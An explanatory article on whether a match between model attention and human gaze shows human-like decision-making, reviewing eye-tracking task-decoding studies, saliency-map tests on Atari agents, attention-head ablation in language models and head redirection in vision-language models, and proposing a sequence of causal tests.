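Human-like gaze is only weak evidence that a model decides as people do. In a September 2026 study of 17 language models, removing attention heads that matched human gaze did less damage on average than removing heads at random. Yet attention can strongly affect a model's output. In a June 2026 study, redirecting fewer than 9% of a vision-language model's heads changed which part of a picture it described. Comparing attention with gaze can't show whether that attention affects the model's decisions, so researchers have to change something in the model and see whether its decisions change too.

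Suppose a driving model and a human driver both look at a pedestrian by the road. This doesn't show that the model uses the pedestrian to decide whether to brake, or that it does so because the pedestrian might step out. The pedestrian may be the only thing in the scene that stands out, so almost any viewer would look there. The model may also look there for a different reason, such as reading the words on the pedestrian's jacket. Or it may attend to the pedestrian but brake because of the car in front.

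A match between a model's gaze and a person's is stronger evidence that the model decides as people do when a model that worked differently would be less likely to produce it. Suppose a model that decides as people do would look at the pedestrian in 95% of street scenes, and a model that looks at whatever stands out would do so in 90%. Seeing a model look at the pedestrian then multiplies the odds in favor of the human-like strategy by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If the pedestrian is half hidden behind a van, and the human-like model would still look there 95% of the time but the other only 10%, the odds rise by a factor of 9.5.

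### Can gaze reveal what a person is doing?

People are a good test of this inference because researchers know which task they assigned. Yarbus showed that the task changes where a person looks. Inferring the task from gaze is harder because people can look at the same places during different tasks.

Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012) tested whether a viewer's task could be identified from their scanpath. They showed people photographs for ten seconds each and asked them to memorize the picture, work out which decade it came from, judge how well the people in it knew each other, or judge how wealthy they were. The researchers then trained classifiers on summaries of each scanpath, such as the number of fixations and the average saccade length. Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data*, list the accuracy as 25.9%, where guessing would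 give 25%. Human judges who looked at the scanpaths couldn't identify the task either. However, the classifiers could identify the picture and the viewer more often than chance.

Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, analyzed the same recordings with a different classifier and identified which of the four tasks a viewer was doing in 34.12% of cases. They also recorded 21 people viewing 15 scenes, including the painting Yarbus used, with his seven questions as the tasks. The classifier was right 24.21% of the time, compared with 14.29% by chance. Neither result is likely to be luck, so gaze carries information about the task. But the classifier was wrong about two-thirds of the time with four tasks and three-quarters of the time with seven.

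Other analyses of the 2012 recordings predicted the task more accurately. *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* reached 37.9% accuracy, and a method that models how gaze moves between clusters of fixations reached 59.6%. The original failure was therefore at least partly due to the method. The 59.6% figure may be somewhat inflated, since several groups tried many methods on the same recordings.

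Average measures of eye movements seem to be a poor guide to what task a viewer is doing. *Eye Movements in Real-World Scene Photographs* (Cronin, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reports on 100 people who viewed 100 scenes, either to memorize them or to judge their beauty. The averages didn't differ between the two tasks, but the distributions and the changes over time did. Cole and colleagues trained a network to identify whether people were searching, memorizing or rating a scene from their raw gaze positions. It was more accurate with positions over time than with a plot of the same path, and it most often confused memorizing with the other two tasks. Classifiers may sometimes fail to tell tasks apart because different tasks can require much the same eye movements.

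Decoding works better when the tasks require clearly different ways of looking. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) compares ordinary reading with searching a text for specific information. Technion's *What can your eye movements reveal when you read a text?* reports about 90% accuracy in telling these goals apart. Both tasks involve reading, so the result can't come from a difference between text and pictures, as it could in some other studies, including *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements* (Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2013). Lines of text make the eyes move in a regular way, so a classifier may recognize that someone is looking at text without learning anything about their goal.

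The picture also affects the scanpath. Cerf, Harel and colleagues tried to identify which of two pictures people had viewed by comparing their fixations with each picture's salience map. They chose correctly in 69% of 441 trials, with no information about what the viewers were thinking. Two viewers with different goals will share some of their gaze pattern because they are looking at the same picture, and so will a person and a machine.

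These experiments are also easier than the machine case in one important way, because the classifier only has to choose from a short list of tasks and every participant has human eyes and a human brain. A researcher who wants to know why a network attends to a pedestrian has no such list, and the real reason may be one nobody has thought of.

### Testing stories about game-playing agents

Researchers often explain an agent's behavior from its attribution maps. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 such claims from 11 papers about game-playing agents. In all of them, researchers took the bright areas of a map to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain what it had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

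Atrey and colleagues recommend making such claims testable by stating them in three parts: which object is bright on the map, what the agent has learned about it, and what the agent does as a result. They tested three claims of their own in Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the score or move an object. Blurring part of the screen can produce a picture that the game would never show. Changing the game itself avoids this because the game draws the new screen.

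The best-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to aim at tunnels, the gaps in the wall that let the ball reach the bricks at the top. The agent's map was bright around a tunnel, which fits this claim. If the claim is true, the bright area should move with the tunnel. But moving the bricks sideways made the area around the tunnel brighter in one direction and dimmer in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

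This result counts against the idea that the agent recognizes tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't rule out that the agent aims at a tunnel in its usual place, because the test measured the map's brightness, not where the agent sent the ball.

The other tests used Amidar, in which the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. The researchers replaced the score with a fixed number, random numbers or a countdown, or occasionally reset it to zero. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts but hardly affected the score's brightness. Differences in brightness correlated only weakly with differences in performance, at 0.04 to 0.27.

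The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, since changing the score affected its play. A person could play well without reading the score. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score, or when a different score would make it play worse.

The measurements didn't support the last claim, which was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach so that it can avoid them. The maps had seemed to show this when the researchers watched them, but moving an enemy closer to the player had almost no effect on the enemy's brightness.

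These experiments show that a person can find a convincing pattern in the maps where none exists, but they covered only two games and one learning algorithm, so they can't show how often such explanations are wrong. Comparing the maps with human gaze could make this problem worse, because people are likely to explain a map that resembles human gaze in human terms.

Beylier and colleagues responded to this criticism in 2025. They used the same test images throughout training, so any change in an object's share of relevance must come from the network rather than from a static feature such as a sharp edge.

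They also tested whether the maps predicted behavior, and this confirmed weaknesses such as relying on the color of the bricks or chasing a useless ball. Beylier and colleagues note that most studies still interpret a few maps from one agent, and they found only two earlier studies that measured such patterns systematically.

### Heads that match gaze but matter little

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested the link between how closely a model's attention heads resemble human gaze and how much the model uses them. People saw a row of seven icons that followed a pattern, such as AAABAAA, and had to choose the eighth (here B, because AAAB repeats). An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each icon, and electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

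The 17 models, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters, received the same patterns as words instead of icons, for instance "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", and had to produce the next word. The study therefore compares people's gaze on a row of pictures with a model's attention to a row of words.

Pinier and colleagues began with the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs most resembled people's brain activity. Nine of them, which they call novelty heads, attended mainly to the item that appeared only once, such as the B. They ranked the heads in all 17 models by how closely their attention matched this profile, then compared the attention of the top 1% with human gaze over seven positions in each of eight patterns. The correlation averaged 0.37 and was positive in every model. Heads that attended to repeated items had a negative correlation with gaze in every model, averaging −0.29.

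The researchers tested which heads mattered by setting head outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked heads, and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. Removing the top 30% of heads in the novelty ranking left accuracy on average 14 percentage points *higher* than random removal did. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 800 of its 5,120 heads in this ranking lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing the 800 heads that contributed most to the right answer in a separate test lowered it to zero.

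A head can attend strongly to an item without having much effect. Its attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. Its output also depends on each item's value vector, which carries the information from that item. The head multiplies each value vector by the item's weight and adds up the results. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on one item, whose value vector has a length of 0.01, and 0.1 on another, whose value vector has a length of 1. Their contributions have lengths of 0.009 and 0.1, so the second item contributes about eleven times as much even though it barely shows up on the attention map. Later layers may also not use the head's output at all.

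The study makes a strong case that matching gaze is a poor way to find the heads a model depends on. Its claim that novelty heads matter less than random ones is less secure, because the random sets had the same number of heads but a different distribution across layers, and removing heads may do more harm in some layers than in others. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers removed 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers as a set of repetition heads. Accuracy fell by 15 points, compared with 5.5 when they removed the repetition heads. So at least some novelty heads matter, and the top of the ranking may include many heads in layers where removal does little damage.

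The match with gaze is also hard to interpret. In five of the eight patterns, the item that appears only once is also the right answer. The correlation between novelty heads and gaze averaged 0.47 in those patterns and 0.12 in the other three. People may have looked at the item because it was unusual or because they had worked out that it was the answer. The heads that contributed most to the right answer also attended to that item in those five patterns, so attention to it didn't distinguish them from heads that contributed less.

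Other heads may also have partly compensated for the missing ones, which would make any single group look less important than it is. Pinier and colleagues tested eight further tasks in Llama-3.1-70B, including retrieving information and continuing prose, and found none that depended especially on novelty heads. The heads could still matter for something the researchers didn't test.

### Heads that control what a model describes

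Attention to images can have a much larger effect. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, studied how Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 1,152 heads, describes comic strips with six panels. They asked it about each panel in turn and measured how much attention each head paid to the panel in question. If A(k, k) is the attention on panel k when the question is about panel k, a head's score is

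gaze score = (1/6) · Σ A(k, k)

averaged over 500 strips. A head that always attends to the same panel, or spreads its attention evenly, can score at most 1/6. A head scores 1 only if it puts all its attention on the right panel every time. Gandikota and Bau call the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. When the model described a whole strip, these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

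This movement could have been a side effect of the description. To test that, the researchers made the heads attend to one chosen panel by blocking their access to the others. They left the remaining heads alone and asked the model what was happening in the strip. Another language model then judged which panel the answer described. It picked the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 tests, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting randomly chosen heads had no such effect, and redirecting all the heads produced gibberish.

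When the researchers also switched the target panel every 50 tokens during a description, the model finished describing one panel and moved on to the next. It kept numbering its descriptions in the usual order, so the gaze heads seem to control what the model describes but not how it organizes the text.

The effect also appeared in ordinary photographs, where redirecting the heads to an object made the model name it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads. Redirection worked less well on small objects. Three Qwen3-VL models of other sizes and three models from other families gave similar results on comics, with success rates of 63 to 73%. Two LLaVA models reached only 35 to 39%, and Bunny reached 8%. Gandikota and Bau suggest that the heads develop only when the part of the model that processes images is trained together with the language model, but they haven't tested this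 directly.

Redirection shows that these heads can control the answer, but a removal test would be needed to show how much the model normally depends on them. The name "gaze heads" can also mislead, because the researchers chose the heads without any human gaze data. People tend to look at things as they talk about them, so a resemblance to human gaze is plausible, but the score measures only whether a head follows the question.

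This may help explain why the two studies got such different results. The gaze score selects heads whose attention changes when the question changes. Pinier and colleagues selected heads by their response to a feature of the sequence, whether or not it helped with the answer. Gandikota and Bau also used a single question to choose heads by how much attention they paid to an image, or by how concentrated that attention was. Redirecting those heads worked better than chance but less well than redirecting the gaze heads. Attention that changes with the task is probably a better sign that the model is using it than attention that just lands in a sensible place.

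The studies differ too much to be sure. One used text and the other images, and redirecting an attention head differs from removing it. A more direct test would record people's gaze as they describe pictures, find the heads in a vision-language model that match it best, and then redirect those heads.

### What a match or a mismatch is good for

Comparing a model's attention with human gaze is still useful for deciding what to test. A network may have thousands of heads and its input may contain dozens of objects, so researchers can't test every combination. They can use human gaze to identify objects that are likely to matter and places where the model's attention differs from what people would expect. If an agent attends to the score display and people don't, researchers have a good reason to change the score and see how the agent responds.

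A mismatch can also reveal a hazard that the model missed. Guo and colleagues found that an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge lost a life after failing to attend to an enemy that a person would have watched. This kind of evidence is strongest when the agent sees only a small patch at a time, because an agent that never looked at the enemy can't have used its current position. An agent that did look may still have ignored what it saw.

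When a model sees the whole image, a lack of attention to an object is weaker evidence that the model ignored it. Even a strong Pong agent's attention map was nearly dark at the approaching ball. A hazard that is dark on one kind of map may also show up on another.

Comparing a model's attention with human gaze can also miss a problem. Beylier and colleagues cite a classifier that relied on a label printed at the bottom of the picture instead of the object. People tend to look at text too, so a gaze map might make this mistake look human-like. Asking people to mark what matters for the decision would probably expose it, because few would mark the label.

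A model whose gaze differs from people's is not necessarily faulty. A machine with sharp vision everywhere doesn't need to look around, and an agent that does look around may search equally well with a different scanpath. Or the only difference may be that the agent skips the pauses people make at uninteresting places. The measured mismatch may even come from the choice of attention heads or attribution method.

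A mismatch between model and human attention matters only if it goes along with worse decisions. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's errors in equally difficult scenes with and without human-like attention. The answer may vary by task, since agents in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest lost lives even when their attention was unusually human-like.

### A sequence of tests

A claim of human-like attention is easiest to test when it specifies which object the model attends to, what the model does with that information, and how this affects the decision. For the driving model, the claim might be that it attends to pedestrians at the curb, uses their posture to predict whether they are about to step out, and brakes if it predicts that they are. The tests below start with those that take the least effort and move on to those that require more control over the scenes or the model.

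1. **Beat trivial baselines.** The model's attention should match people's gaze better than the center of the image does, and better than human gaze from other street scenes. A salience map is also worth including, since pedestrians often stand out from the road.

2. **Change the task.** Researchers can show the same street and ask for the color of a parked car. People's gaze will move toward the car, and the model's attention should move with it. If it stays on the pedestrian, the pedestrian probably attracts the model whatever the goal. The change in the model's attention should match the change in people's gaze, since two maps of one street will have a lot in common anyway.

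3. **Mask or move the attended object.** If the model uses the pedestrian, removing them should make it less likely to brake, and moving them away from the curb should have a similar effect. Changing something equally large that the model doesn't attend to should matter less. The altered scenes have to look realistic, or the model may react to the editing. To test whether it uses posture, researchers can turn the pedestrian away from the road and leave everything else in place. They should also show these scenes to human drivers. If people brake less when the pedestrian turns away and the model doesn't, the two attend to the same object but use different information from it.

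4. **Ablate the mechanism.** Disabling the heads that attend to pedestrians should make the model worse at braking for them, and should affect other skills, such as staying in lane, much less. The comparison needs random heads from the same layers, because of the problem in the study by Pinier and colleagues. If nothing happens, other heads may be compensating, so researchers should also try redirecting the heads to an empty part of the pavement. A model that then stops braking for pedestrians does use these heads, even if it can manage without them.

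5. **Try new scenes.** The results should hold on other streets, at night, and with pedestrians in unfamiliar places. The agent in Breakout shows why, since the pattern on its map didn't survive when the tunnel moved. Researchers should also repeat the tests on several separately trained copies of the model.
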